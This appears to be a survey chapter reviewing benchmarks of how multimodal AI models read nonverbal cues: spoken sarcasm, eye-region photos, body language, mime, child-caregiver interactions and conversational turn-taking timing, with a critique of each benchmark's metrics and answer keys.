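The choice of text-only baseline also matters. On transcripts of the scripted sentences, GPT-audio tended to make fewer errors when the mismatch was larger, but GPT-5.2 did not, although the two were about equally accurate overall. Comparing GPT-5.2 on transcripts with GPT-audio on recordings would therefore mix the effect of the sound with the difference between the models. The strongest text model is still the best check on a test's wording, but measuring what the sound adds requires testing the same model with and without the recording.

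## Spoken sarcasm and the false alarms that sound produces

A model that ignores tone will miss an angry or sad voice, but one that responds to tone can mistake simple excitement for sarcasm. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this second mistake with recordings of comedy in *When Models Hear What They Expect*.

Sarcasm is a natural test because a speaker's delivery can contradict the words. *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "You did really well", which becomes sarcastic if the speaker stresses "really". But sometimes the words are enough, since few people would take "It's so much fun working at 2 am" as sincere.

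### The recordings and the five inputs

The English clips come from *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (Ray, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which collects 601 sarcastic and 601 non-sarcastic lines, mostly from sitcoms such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Annotators read each line, then read the earlier dialogue, and then watched the video. About 14% of the sarcastic lines were clear from their own words, 55% needed the earlier dialogue, and 30% depended on the voice or the picture.

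The Mandarin clips come from *A Multimodal Chinese Dataset for Cross-lingual Sarcasm Detection* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The 2,705 clips, about half of them sarcastic, are from 139 performers on a stand-up comedy show. They average 14 seconds and include the build-up to the remark, while the English lines average about 4 seconds.

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and the larger Qwen3-Omni, without training them on the clips. The models received the transcript, the sound, a filtered version of the sound, or the transcript with either version of the sound. They did not get the earlier dialogue separately, so for many English lines they lacked context the annotators had relied on.

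The filter removes everything above 300 Hz. The pitch of most speaking voices is below that, so the melody, rhythm and pauses remain, but most of the detail that distinguishes one vowel or consonant from another is lost. The filter also removes some of a voice's roughness or breathiness, and any pitch peaks above 300 Hz. The result sounds rather like someone talking in the next room. To check that the words were gone, the researchers ran speech-recognition software on the clips. The software got 9% of the characters wrong in the full English recordings and 91% in the filtered ones.

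### More sarcasm caught, and more false alarms

The study scores the models with F1, which depends on how many sarcastic clips a model catches, how many it misses, and how many sincere clips it wrongly flags (false alarms):

F1 = (2 × caught) ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The table gives F1 on the largest part of each collection, which contains 70% of the clips:

| | Qwen2.5-Omni, English | Qwen3-Omni, English | Qwen2.5-Omni, Mandarin | Qwen3-Omni, Mandarin |
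|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 63.2 | 67.2 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| Sound | 52.3 | 66.6 | 63.1 | 69.6 |
| Filtered sound | 50.3 | 23.7 | 59.0 | 11.6 |
| Transcript and sound | 60.3 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| Transcript and filtered sound | 58.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 69.4 |
| Always answering "sarcastic" | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

The last row shows a weakness of F1. When half of the clips are sarcastic, a model that flags every clip scores 67%, while one that guesses at random scores about 50%. A model can therefore raise its F1 just by answering "sarcastic" more often.

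Adding the sound to the transcript raised Qwen3-Omni's F1 by an average of 2.7 points across the three parts of the English collection and 5.3 points across the three parts of the Mandarin one. The English gain comes entirely from the two small parts, which have about 180 clips each. Weighting each part by its size would reduce the English gain to roughly 0.3 points.

The errors changed much more than F1 did. With the sound added, Qwen3-Omni's false alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips in English and 8.6% in Mandarin, while its misses fell by 7.5% and 9.7%. Accuracy therefore fell by 2.3 points in English and rose by 1.1 in Mandarin. The model caught more of the real sarcasm, although Chen, Wei and colleagues write that sound increased false alarms without improving detection. Sound mainly made the model more likely to call a clip sarcastic, a shift towards one answer similar to Gemini's preference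 for "strangers" on FriendBench.

An invented example shows how F1 can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose that 50 of 100 clips are sarcastic, and that a model catches 30 of them and raises 12 false alarms. With the sound added, it catches 38 and raises 22:

before: 60 ÷ (60 + 20 + 12) = 0.65

after: 76 ÷ (76 + 12 + 22) = 0.69

F1 has gone up by four points, but the model now gets 66 clips right instead of 68.

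The false alarms would matter more outside a balanced test. According to Gao and colleagues, over 95% of natural speech is not sarcastic, and even in *The Big Bang Theory*, Castro and colleagues' two annotators agreed that 98% of the lines were not sarcastic. If Qwen3-Omni's English error rates carried over to 1,000 ordinary remarks, 50 of them sarcastic, the model would catch about 8 more sarcastic remarks with sound than without it, but would wrongly flag about 186 more sincere ones.

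The size of the effect depends on the model. Sound barely changed Qwen2.5-Omni's false alarms in English and raised them by 4.7% of clips in Mandarin. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, they rose by 13.2% of clips in English and 4.6% in Mandarin. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that adding channels corrected some errors and introduced others on the same two collections.

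A gain from adding a channel therefore doesn't show that a model understood the cue in it. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) tests sarcasm detection on 214 statements from German satirical television. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.7% with only the transcript, 67.0% with only the sound and 86.9% with both. These scores average the F1 for sarcastic and non-sarcastic statements, so a model that flagged everything would get only about 36%. This makes the average a better measure, but it doesn't show which errors the sound removed and which it added. Given only one channel, people did best with the sound and Gemini did best with the transcript.

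### What the false alarms sounded like

Neither Qwen model could reliably detect sarcasm from the filtered sound alone. Qwen3-Omni labeled almost nothing as sarcastic, perhaps because its training included little speech like this. The task is also hard for people. In an older experiment, 127 listeners of filtered speech could distinguish posed sarcasm, but not spontaneous sarcasm, from sincere speech.

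When Qwen3-Omni also had the transcript, the filtered sound raised its false alarms by 12.0% of clips in English and 7.6% in Mandarin, about as much as the full voice did. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to melody and timing. In one English clip, a character says "You had no relationship!!" and means it, but the model's written reasoning described the filtered voice as a "playful exaggeration" that contradicted the words. Models can invent such explanations, as did the ones that described voices they had never received, so the researchers also measured the recordings.

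They took 66 measurements of each clip's pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. They compared sarcastic clips with non-sarcastic ones, and then compared the false alarms with non-sarcastic clips that the model had judged correctly:

| | What marked the sarcastic clips | What marked the false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| English | Louder peaks, lower pitch, longer duration | Higher pitch peaks, wider pitch range, more pauses |
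| Mandarin | More pausing in total, longer duration, more rises and falls in pitch | Higher average pitch, more irregular pauses |

In English, the models' errors were associated with high pitch, even though the sarcastic lines were lower in pitch than the others. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, with the models mistaking expressive speech for sarcasm in both languages.

The measurements alone only weakly support this. The differences between false alarms and correctly judged clips were small (0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations). In English, only four were significant, and with 66 measurements and a 5% threshold, about three would be significant by chance.

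The descriptions of real sarcasm also have problems. The three Mandarin markers all increase with clip length, and Gao and colleagues' annotators cut the clips by hand, choosing a sarcastic passage first and then a sincere one nearby, so the markers may partly reflect where they cut. In English, the lower pitch may partly reflect who is speaking. For example, every clip of Dorothy from *The Golden Girls* in Castro and colleagues' original collection is sarcastic, so her natural voice counts as a sign of sarcasm.

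### Raising the pitch and stretching the pauses

A better test changes only the suspected cue in a recording and keeps the words and speaker the same. Chen, Wei and colleagues took non-sarcastic clips that the models had judged correctly and that had not been used to identify the stereotype. They raised the pitch by 8.8% (about one and a half semitones), using software that cuts the voice into tiny overlapping pieces and reassembles them closer together. They also lengthened existing pauses, by about half in English.

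After these changes, the two models called 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin clips sarcastic. The highest rate came from Qwen3-Omni when it was given the transcript and filtered sound. That rate is based on only 95 English clips, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way. When the researchers made the opposite changes to clips that the models had wrongly flagged, 30% to 56% of the answers changed to "not sarcastic".

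This is much stronger evidence than the measurements, but it lacks a control. A small disturbance may change a model's answer on any clip near its threshold, and the processing slightly lowered the sound quality, which alone would flip some answers in both directions. Running clips through the same software without changing the pitch or pauses would show how many answers flip for this reason. Such flips are unlikely to account for a rate of 61%, but they could account for much of the result on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which changed its answer on only 5% to 17% of the altered clips.

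It is also unclear whether all of these answers were wrong. The label "not sarcastic" describes the original recording, and a higher voice with longer pauses might sound sarcastic to people too. Chen, Wei and colleagues checked that the words were still intelligible but did not report asking listeners how the altered clips sounded. If most listeners heard sarcasm in them, the models' answers would match human perception and would not be errors.

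### Laughter, labels and scripts

Both collections contain audience laughter, which models could use as a shortcut for detecting sarcasm. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore removed it with noise-reduction software before all their tests. The models then raised fewer false alarms but missed more sarcasm when they had only the sound, and their F1 generally fell. The models may have been treating laughter as a sign of sarcasm, which would explain both changes, or the software may have also removed part of the voice. Either way, a benchmark that keeps the laughter measures something different from one that removes it.

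Whether an answer counts as a false alarm also depends on the labels, and some of the English "false alarms" are probably lines that a reasonable viewer would call sarcastic. When Castro and colleagues' two annotators first labelled lines from *The Big Bang Theory*, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.15, and it rose to 0.23 after they discussed some of their differences. Agreement was 0.59 for the other shows. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) criticises the collection as small, scripted and low in agreement. Ray and colleagues, who doubled its size, report a kappa of 0.595, and Gao and colleagues report 0.74 for the Mandarin clips.

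The sound does seem to contain information about sarcasm that a model can learn. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained models on Castro and colleagues' clips and measured how much each channel reduced the uncertainty about whether a line was sarcastic. The initial uncertainty was 0.98 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The words reduced it by 0.016 bits and the sound by 0.22. The figure for sound probably overstates the role of tone, because a trained model can also learn from laughter or recognise a character who is always sarcastic. The text model was also an old one, GPT-2, and neither model had the earlier dialogue.

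Comedy is also an unrepresentative sample of sarcasm. Performers want the whole audience to get the joke, while a colleague who says "Great, thanks for that" may want to be able to deny the sarcasm.

### How much the sound of sarcasm varies

Phoneticians don't agree on what sarcasm sounds like. *A novel task to evaluate irony comprehension and its essential elements* tallied 22 studies of ironic speech, of which 16 reported slower speech, 12 greater loudness and 6 lower pitch. Even among studies of English, some found a lower average pitch in sarcasm and others a higher one. *Is there an Ironic Tone of Voice?* analysed spontaneous irony from talk radio and found that it differed from other speech only in how much the loudness varied, and only in the clearest examples.

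In *Recognizing sarcasm without language*, English and Cantonese speakers recognised sarcasm in their own language but did little better than chance in the other. A model that applied one language's cues to another could make the same errors. Annotators and human comparison groups need to know the language they are judging, even when the words have been filtered out.

Two languages are too few to show that the models' stereotype is the same everywhere, and the clips in the two languages also differ in genre and length. Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest that sound helped more in Mandarin because pitch distinguishes words in that language. But the Chinese characters in the transcript already identify most of the words, so the longer clips and the stand-up delivery are at least as plausible an explanation. Researchers could separate these effects by recording the same kind of conversation in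 several languages, with several speakers each saying the same lines both sincerely and sarcastically.

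## Faces and bodies in the eyes test, body-language clips and mime

Tests of how well models read faces and bodies need pictures, and the most widely used one shows only people's eyes.

### The eyes test and GPT-4o's scores

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test has 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes. The test-taker picks which of four words, such as "concerned", "panicked", "friendly" and "serious", best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Random guessing gives an average score of 25%.

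The photographs come from magazines, and nobody recorded what the people in them felt. The developers, led by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, chose the words themselves and tried them out on eight judges. At least five judges had to pick the intended answer, according to *Does Having a Sibling Affect Autistic People's Empathy?* The developers then showed 40 pictures to 225 people and kept the 36 for which at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*). A right answer therefore means agreeing with most of the people in one British study. In a later study in China, more than 60% of people chose a "wrong" word for one picture and less than 30% chose the "right" one, so the researchers changed the answer key.

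In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) gave the eyes test to 51 people and to GPT-4o, a multimodal model OpenAI released that year. GPT-4o did better than people on upright pictures and worse on upside-down ones. Turning the pictures upside down lowered people's accuracy by about 15% and GPT-4o's by more than 50%.

The items are free to download and more than 1,500 studies have used them, so GPT-4o may have seen the pictures and the answers in training. Strachan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a newer version from *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* (Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues, 2024). This version has 37 colour photographs of actors of several races, simpler words, and an answer key based on the state each actor was posing. It came out in April 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.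 The results followed the same pattern.

Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, give exact scores for upright pictures, using 17,680 people's answers to the original test and 9,295 people's answers to the multiracial one:

| | Original test | Multiracial test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o without examples | 89% | 81% |
| GPT-4o with ten solved examples | 91% | 85% |

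Without examples, GPT-4o led by 18 points on the original test and 19 on the multiracial one. If it had been recalling answers to the old pictures, its lead should have shrunk on the new ones. The scores with examples are less trustworthy because the 37 multiracial pictures share only 17 right answers, and each right answer comes with the same three wrong ones. A model that has seen one picture solved may therefore recognise the set of words when it reappears.

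Neither study tested GPT-4o on the words without the pictures, but the upside-down faces give partial evidence that the four words alone didn't give the answer away. If they had, turning the pictures over would have made little difference, but GPT-4o's score on the multiracial test fell below chance. For example, it systematically called threatening faces "scared", the mistake people made least often. This may be because lowered inner eyebrows, a sign of anger, look raised when the picture is upside down.

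GPT-4o also did better on White faces than on others, while people did equally well on both. The abstract of the 2026 journal version by Strachan and colleagues does not mention this difference.

Akben and colleagues also had groups of people, and groups of separate GPT-4o runs, vote on each picture. The groups of people scored higher, although the average person did much worse than GPT-4o. Voting helps GPT-4o less because it tends to repeat the same mistakes from run to run. On the original test, the result is also close to circular, because the answer scored as correct is the one most people gave. A large enough group of similar people will reproduce that answer whether or not it is true.

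### Whether the eyes test measures mind-reading

If all 36 items in the eyes test measure one ability, a single factor should explain which items people tend to get right together. Higgins and colleagues checked this in nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each. They also tested a model with separate factors for positive, negative and neutral expressions. Neither model fitted any of the datasets, and they found no other model with several factors that fitted better.

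The test also often has low internal consistency, meaning that its items don't reliably measure the same thing. The usual measure of this, alpha, has a conventional minimum of .70. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a review of 1,461 studies that used the test. Alpha ranged from .17 to .96 in 132 of them, and more than half of the estimates were below .70. Only 37% of the studies reported any of six kinds of evidence for the test's validity, and Higgins and colleagues say this evidence was frequently weak.

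Scores are also strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately to other measures of emotion perception. Someone who does not know what "despondent" means will struggle with an item that depends on it, however well they read faces. This gives a language model an advantage, but vocabulary probably does not explain most of GPT-4o's lead, which was just as large on the test with simpler words.

Researchers who defend or continue to use the test have several replies. *The relationship between subconstructs of empathy and general cognitive ability* argues that a test can be reliable even if its items are dissimilar, and cites a correlation of .83 between people's scores on two occasions. *Development and validation of the Korean version* (Lee, Nam and Hur, 2020) found that the three-factor model did fit data from 200 adults. Autistic people score lower on average, as the theory behind the test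 predicts. Unlike most theory-of-mind tests, the test is hard enough to reveal differences among ordinary adults. In one study, its scores correlated at .49 with those on a test based on a short story.

The first reply is right about reliability, but the test could be reliably measuring vocabulary. Verbal skill could also explain the correlation with the short-story test, since both tests require it. The Korean study has a small sample for a 36-item test, and its evidence on validity is odd. Scores were unrelated to a questionnaire on cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel, and the researchers counted this in the test's favour as evidence that the two measured different things. But the eyes test is supposed to measure that ability. The scores may be unrelated because people are poor judges of their own skill, as FriendBench's raters may have been.

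Even strong evidence that people who do well on the test also tend to notice when a friend is upset would not settle what a model's score means, because a model may have one skill without the other. GPT-4o's trouble with upside-down faces shows that its abilities are not linked in the way people's are. Its 89% shows an impressive but narrow ability to match words to upright photographs of eyes about as English-speaking adults do.

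### Whether a face shows an emotion

The eyes test is part of a larger dispute about what faces reveal. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence that facial movements reveal emotions. They accepted that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But we can infer anger from a scowl only if angry people scowl reliably and other people rarely do, across cultures and situations. They concluded that the evidence falls well short of this. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

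An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose people are angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowl in 30% of those, which makes 15 angry scowls. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 950 moments, that adds about 48 more:

15 ÷ (15 + 48) ≈ 0.24

Someone who took every scowl for anger would be wrong about three times out of four.

Alan Cowen and colleagues replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that most of this evidence concerns six emotions and one stereotyped face for each. They argued that real expressions are more varied, and that they often blend emotions and involve the voice and body as well as the face. Studies that allow for this find that people can distinguish more than twenty emotions. In 2021 Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse facial expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. Sixteen expressions tended to occur in particular kinds of situation,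 such as weddings or sports, and these associations were about 70% the same across 12 world regions.

This is good evidence that people use expressions in regular ways, but weaker evidence that a face shows what someone feels, because the network learned its labels from human raters and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an expression that is a poor guide to emotion by itself can be a good one in context. Suppose the 1,000 moments in the example above all came from heated arguments, and people were angry in half of them. With the same rates of scowling, there would be 150 angry scowls and 25 others, so a scowl would now mean anger 86% of the time.

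Barrett's argument implies that an emotion word attached to a bare face records what observers would call the face, so a model that scores well on a benchmark of such labels has learned a convention. That helps predict how other people will react to a face, but it should not be called detecting emotion. If Cowen and colleagues are right, labels can give some information about feelings, but they should allow for blends, and the model needs the situation, the voice and the body. The eyes test does badly on either view because it removes the context and most of the face and accepts only one word.

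### Body language in four-second clips

A model can misjudge a video clip either by missing a movement, such as a woman touching her neck, or by seeing it and drawing the wrong conclusion.

*Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Motion2Mind, a benchmark that scores detecting a cue separately from explaining it. It has 1,022 items based on four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows. In the detection task, a model judges whether a given cue appears in the clip or picks the right cue from four. In the explanation task, the question names the cue and provides the surrounding dialogue, and the model chooses what the cue reveals about the person. For some items, the correct answer is that the cue reveals nothing in particular.

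On the yes-or-no detection task, psychologists scored 89%, other graduate students 92% and OpenAI's o1 only 45%. A very small model, InternVL3-2B, scored 95.6%, apparently by answering "yes" almost every time, which works only if the cue appears in nearly all the clips. The task therefore measures hits and almost ignores false alarms, so o1's low score may partly reflect a bias towards answering "no" rather than a failure to see the cue. The four-option version avoids this problem. The models scored between 59% and 68% on it, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but Lee and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

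The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the explanation task. The last column is a recalculation:

| | Cues with a meaning | Cues without one | All, as reported | All, with the models' mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 76.3 | 86.3 | 81.3 | 78 |
| Other students | 63.3 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 65 |
| o1 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 65.5 | 30.0 | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The recalculation is necessary because the reported totals are not comparable. Working back from the scores, cues without a meaning made up about a sixth of the models' questions but half or more of the people's. With the models' mix, the students' total would be:

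(0.83 × 63.3) + (0.17 × 73.3) ≈ 65

This puts them only two or three points ahead of o1. The human scores also come from just nine people who answered 50 questions each.

The models did about as well as the students on cues that had a meaning. They did worse on cues that had none, because they tended to assign one anyway. In one clip, someone is simply sitting forward, and o1 interpreted this as a wish to show empathy. The question may encourage such interpretations, since naming a cue suggests that it matters.

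The answer key is also weak because all its meanings come from one popular dictionary of body language by Joe Navarro, a former FBI agent. The book lists about five possible meanings for each cue, and annotators used the context to choose between them, which partly answers Barrett's objection. But when Lee and colleagues asked people and models to match the book's cues to its meanings without any clips, the larger models beat the psychologists. The models may have learned from the book or from others like it. The answer key may also be unreliable if trained psychologists often disagree with it.

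### Mime and objects that are not there

Mime removes words and props. A viewer has to work out from arm movements that someone is pretending to play a violin, so mime is a demanding visual test. It also avoids much of the dispute about emotions, because the correct answer is the action the performer meant to show.

For *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded two actors with motion-capture equipment and used the 86 recordings to animate a computer-generated figure. People named the action correctly 89.5% of the time in their own words and 99.6% of the time when given four options. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 19.8% and 52.3%.

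Animation also let the researchers change the scene without changing the movement. With the figure in a fitting place, such as a basketball court for a basketball shot, Gemini's score when answering in its own words rose from 19.8% to 51.2%. In an unsuitable place, it fell to 12.8%. People scored about 90% whatever the background. The models did about as well as people on ordinary footage, but the setting and objects there usually match the action, so a high score may depend heavily on those cues.

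Cho and colleagues asked Gemini to describe what it saw before answering, to find out where it went wrong. About 80% of its failures followed a wrong or incomplete description of the movement. In about 15%, it described the movement correctly but misinterpreted it. This is the most direct evidence on the two errors, and it suggests that Gemini had more trouble seeing the movements than interpreting them.

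The split is less clear than the percentages make it look. Most of the faulty descriptions were partly right, and a model's description may not match the information it used to answer. Seeing and interpreting also overlap. Cho and colleagues counted Gemini's description of someone swinging an arm forward "as if releasing a ball" as correct, though Gemini then answered "bowling" instead of "baseball pitch". Nobody releases a ball in the animation, so the description already contains an interpretation.

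Longer performances test whether a model can follow a whole story. For *MimeQA*, Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues collected 101 mime videos from YouTube, averaging four and a half minutes, and wrote 806 questions about them. Some questions are about what object the mime is pretending to hold, some about why a character did something, and others about the whole plot. Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4o grades the answers. It agreed with a human grader 92% of the time.

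People answered 86% of the questions correctly. The open models scored about 20% and GPT-4o scored 31.3%. The best and most recent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38.3%. On questions about imagined objects and activities, people scored 89.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.4%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading models can do now.

Without the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 15.5%, so it was getting a good deal of information from the picture. InternVL2.5's score fell only from 21.6% to 20.6%. Written words in the picture also seemed to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44.8% right on videos with signs or banners and 31.8% on the rest, though the videos with text may also have had easier plots.

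Li and colleagues sorted the errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro made on 20 of the videos. Imagined objects accounted for 40% and subtle behaviour for 24%. In another 16%, the model answered from the wording of the question, for instance by assuming that surgeons behave professionally when the mimes showed them leaving a phone inside a patient. The imagined-object category mixes the two kinds of error. In one video, a boy falls down after a girl throws an imaginary firecracker, and the model answered that a flower pot had hit him. It may have missed the throw, or detected it and misidentified the object.

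One way to separate these is to supply the missing perception and see whether the answer improves. When the researchers stated in their question that a man had lifted two children, not just raised his hands, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered that he went on to juggle them. This is a single example. In a larger trial, the team gave Qwen2.5-VL action labels from separate body-tracking software. Its score on imagined objects and activities rose from 2.3% to 7.0%. The team calls this gain critical, but it is a rise from one correct answer to three out of 43. The model's score on theory-of-mind questions fell from 52% to 35%, partly because the software had made mistakes such as labelling a quarrel as nausea. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do with accurate perception.

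### Young children and their caregivers

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents NEST, a benchmark of 1,208 clips, lasting about 12 seconds, of young children, mostly at home with a caregiver. Unlike mimes, the children don't exaggerate so that an audience can follow them. Annotators labelled the clips with the sound off, recording who looked at what, who did what and how the other person responded. The labels mostly describe visible events, so the dispute over faces and feelings hardly affects them.

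The table gives scores on the clips from publicly available collections:

| | People | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age, location and main activity | 82.1% | 88.5% | 82.6% |
| What people look at and do | 92.4% | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| How people respond to each other | 86.5% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Overall | 87.5% | 76.0% | 73.4% |

Qwen3.5 27B did better than people at describing the scene and much worse at following the interaction. An overall score would not show this difference. Huynh and colleagues tested cheaper commercial models, such as GPT-5 mini, but no flagships, so the best models of late 2026 may well score higher.

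Removing the video lowered the models' scores by an average of 32%, and giving them a transcript instead recovered little of that loss. Adding the transcript to the video raised scores by only 1%. The video was likely to matter more than the transcript, because the team chose most of the clips for their eye contact or shared attention and labeled them without sound.

Several results suggest that the models sometimes fail to see what happened. Their median accuracy on questions about what happened at a given moment was about 44% for actions shorter than a second and 60% for those of five seconds or more. A model that samples only a few frames will miss more of the short actions. On whether two people were attending to the same thing, no general-purpose model scored above 62%, compared with 93% for people. A gaze-tracking program much smaller than any of these models scored 64.7%.

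About a fifth of the clips show no reaction, as when a caregiver holds out a toy and the child keeps looking elsewhere. Huynh and colleagues included them to catch models that report a reaction just because one would be normal. But the models' more striking fault was missing reactions that did happen. They found 54% to 57% of reactions between an adult and a child, and only about 40% of those between two children or two adults. In Motion2Mind, models had the opposite problem of over-interpretation. The question there specifies which movement to interpret, while in NEST the model has to find the reaction itself.

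The models were also worse at saying what followed an action than at saying what had caused one. Huynh and colleagues suggest that many responses to an offered toy are equally plausible, while a child who reaches for a toy has usually just been offered it. That would make effects harder to guess than causes, but the clip shows what the child did, and people got 94% of the questions about effects right, compared with 86% of those about causes. So the models were probably relying on what usually happens rather than on what the clip showed.

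When models described a clip in their own words, they left out most of what the annotators had recorded. GPT-5 mini mentioned 44% of it, and no other model mentioned more than 22%. A model with a low score may still have detected the movements it left out, because models often wrote something like "playing with toys" about clips on which they had answered the specific questions correctly. Training the 9B version of Qwen3.5 on 485 other clips raised its share from 11% to 23%, about the same as the 27B version before training. The same training did not improve the 27B version.

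## Timing and the scoring of when a system speaks

NEST and the other video tests cover interactions that are already over, and a model can take as long as it needs to answer. In a live conversation, the timing of speech is itself a nonverbal cue. The two seconds of silence before "Great, thanks for that" helped make it sound like a complaint.

### How people time their turns

In 2009 Stivers and colleagues measured how quickly people answered yes-or-no questions in videos of everyday conversation in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds and ranged from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Gaps after questions seem typical of gaps between turns in general. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* cites a comparison in Dutch that found no significant difference between the two.

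A gap of 200 milliseconds between turns is about as short as the fastest human reaction to an expected signal. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* points out that people need at least 600 milliseconds to find and prepare a word. Listeners must therefore predict how a turn will end and start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking.

The figure of 200 milliseconds depends on what researchers count. Listeners often say "mm-hm" or "yeah" to encourage a speaker to go on, which linguists call a backchannel. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* notes that many of the measured gaps come before backchannels or before turns that open with a filler, which presumably take less planning. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages with an average gap of only 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces*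 reports a longer average of 750 milliseconds between questions and answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language.

Because people expect quick answers, a delay carries meaning. Stivers and colleagues found that confirming answers came faster than denying ones. Someone who asks "Are you coming on Saturday?" and hears nothing for a second may well expect a no.

A transcript leaves out this second of silence. It also puts an "mm-hm" on its own line, as if the speaker had stopped to let the listener say it. Text chat removes the timing decisions because the user sends only finished messages. The model never has to judge whether the user is done, and it can't signal agreement while the user is still writing. A full-duplex system, which listens while it speaks, has to make these decisions throughout the conversation.

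### Full-Duplex-Bench and its successors

Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, created the test that most later ones extend or criticise. A program plays 727 short clips of a user's speech to a system and records what the system says and when. The clips cover four situations:

| Situation | What the user does | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| Pause handling | Pauses in the middle of a turn | The system doesn't take over |
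| Backchannelling | Talks at length | The system says "mm-hm" when people would and doesn't take over |
| Smooth turn-taking | Finishes a turn | The system takes over quickly |
| User interruption | Cuts in on the system | The system responds quickly and to the point |

The main measure is the takeover rate, the share of clips in which the system takes the turn. Silence and backchannels don't count as takeovers, but any other speech does. A backchannel must last less than a second and contain fewer than two words. The second measure is latency, the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply, averaged over the clips in which the system takes over.

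Neither measure means much alone. A system that replies to only a tenth of turns can have excellent latency if those replies are fast. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) reports that the official scoring program records a delay of zero whenever a system starts before the user has finished, so speaking too early improves the average latency.

Version 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench has 498 clips in which people talk over the system. *DiffuPlex* (2026) lists four kinds: the user interrupts, the user says "mm-hm", the user speaks to someone else, or other people talk in the background. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) had a voice model hold whole conversations with the system under test, for instance to book a table or change an order from cold coffee to hot. A second model then rated the turn-taking from a timed transcript, and its ratings correlated at .61 with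 people's.

*Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that an automated examiner makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what current models can do. Researchers still rely on the recorded clips, and *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) reported results on the first two versions in November.

### How a considerate silence becomes a failure

Suppose a user tells a voice assistant, "My mother died in March, and I still pick up the phone to call her. Why do I do that?" A friend might say nothing for three or four seconds. On a test of smooth turn-taking, a system that waited three seconds would score worse on latency than one that replied after 0.3 seconds. If a test credited only replies within two seconds, the friend's silence would count as a failure to respond.

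This criticism applies more to the general rule than to the clips in Full-Duplex-Bench. Lin and colleagues chose turn-taking clips in which the next speaker had replied within 0.4 seconds, so a person had in fact replied quickly in each one. They also describe their measures as descriptive and leave developers to decide which behaviours matter. But their choice of clips excludes every case in which the listener waited after a person finished a turn. A system that always replies instantly can lose points for talking during a user's pauses, but not for answering a difficult question too quickly.

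### TACT and the speaker's intent

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, argue that the right moment to reply depends on what the speaker wants. Their benchmark, TACT, has 9,728 episodes, mostly from recordings of real conversations between two people. Three to five annotators labelled the speaker's intent in each one as one of six kinds. Shamsaie and Modarressi then fitted a curve to the times at which people replied to each kind. Times count from the end of the speaker's turn, and the last column shows how often annotators found it acceptable to say nothing:

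| What the speaker is doing | Share of episodes | When people reply, if they do | Silence acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an immediate answer | 31.6% | Mean 0.4 s | 5% |
| Pausing but keeping the turn | 18.2% | Median 3.0 s | 90% |
| Asking something that needs thought | 16.1% | Median 1.9 s | 40% |
| Inviting a backchannel or other brief help | 15.3% | Most often 0.19 s before the end | 45% |
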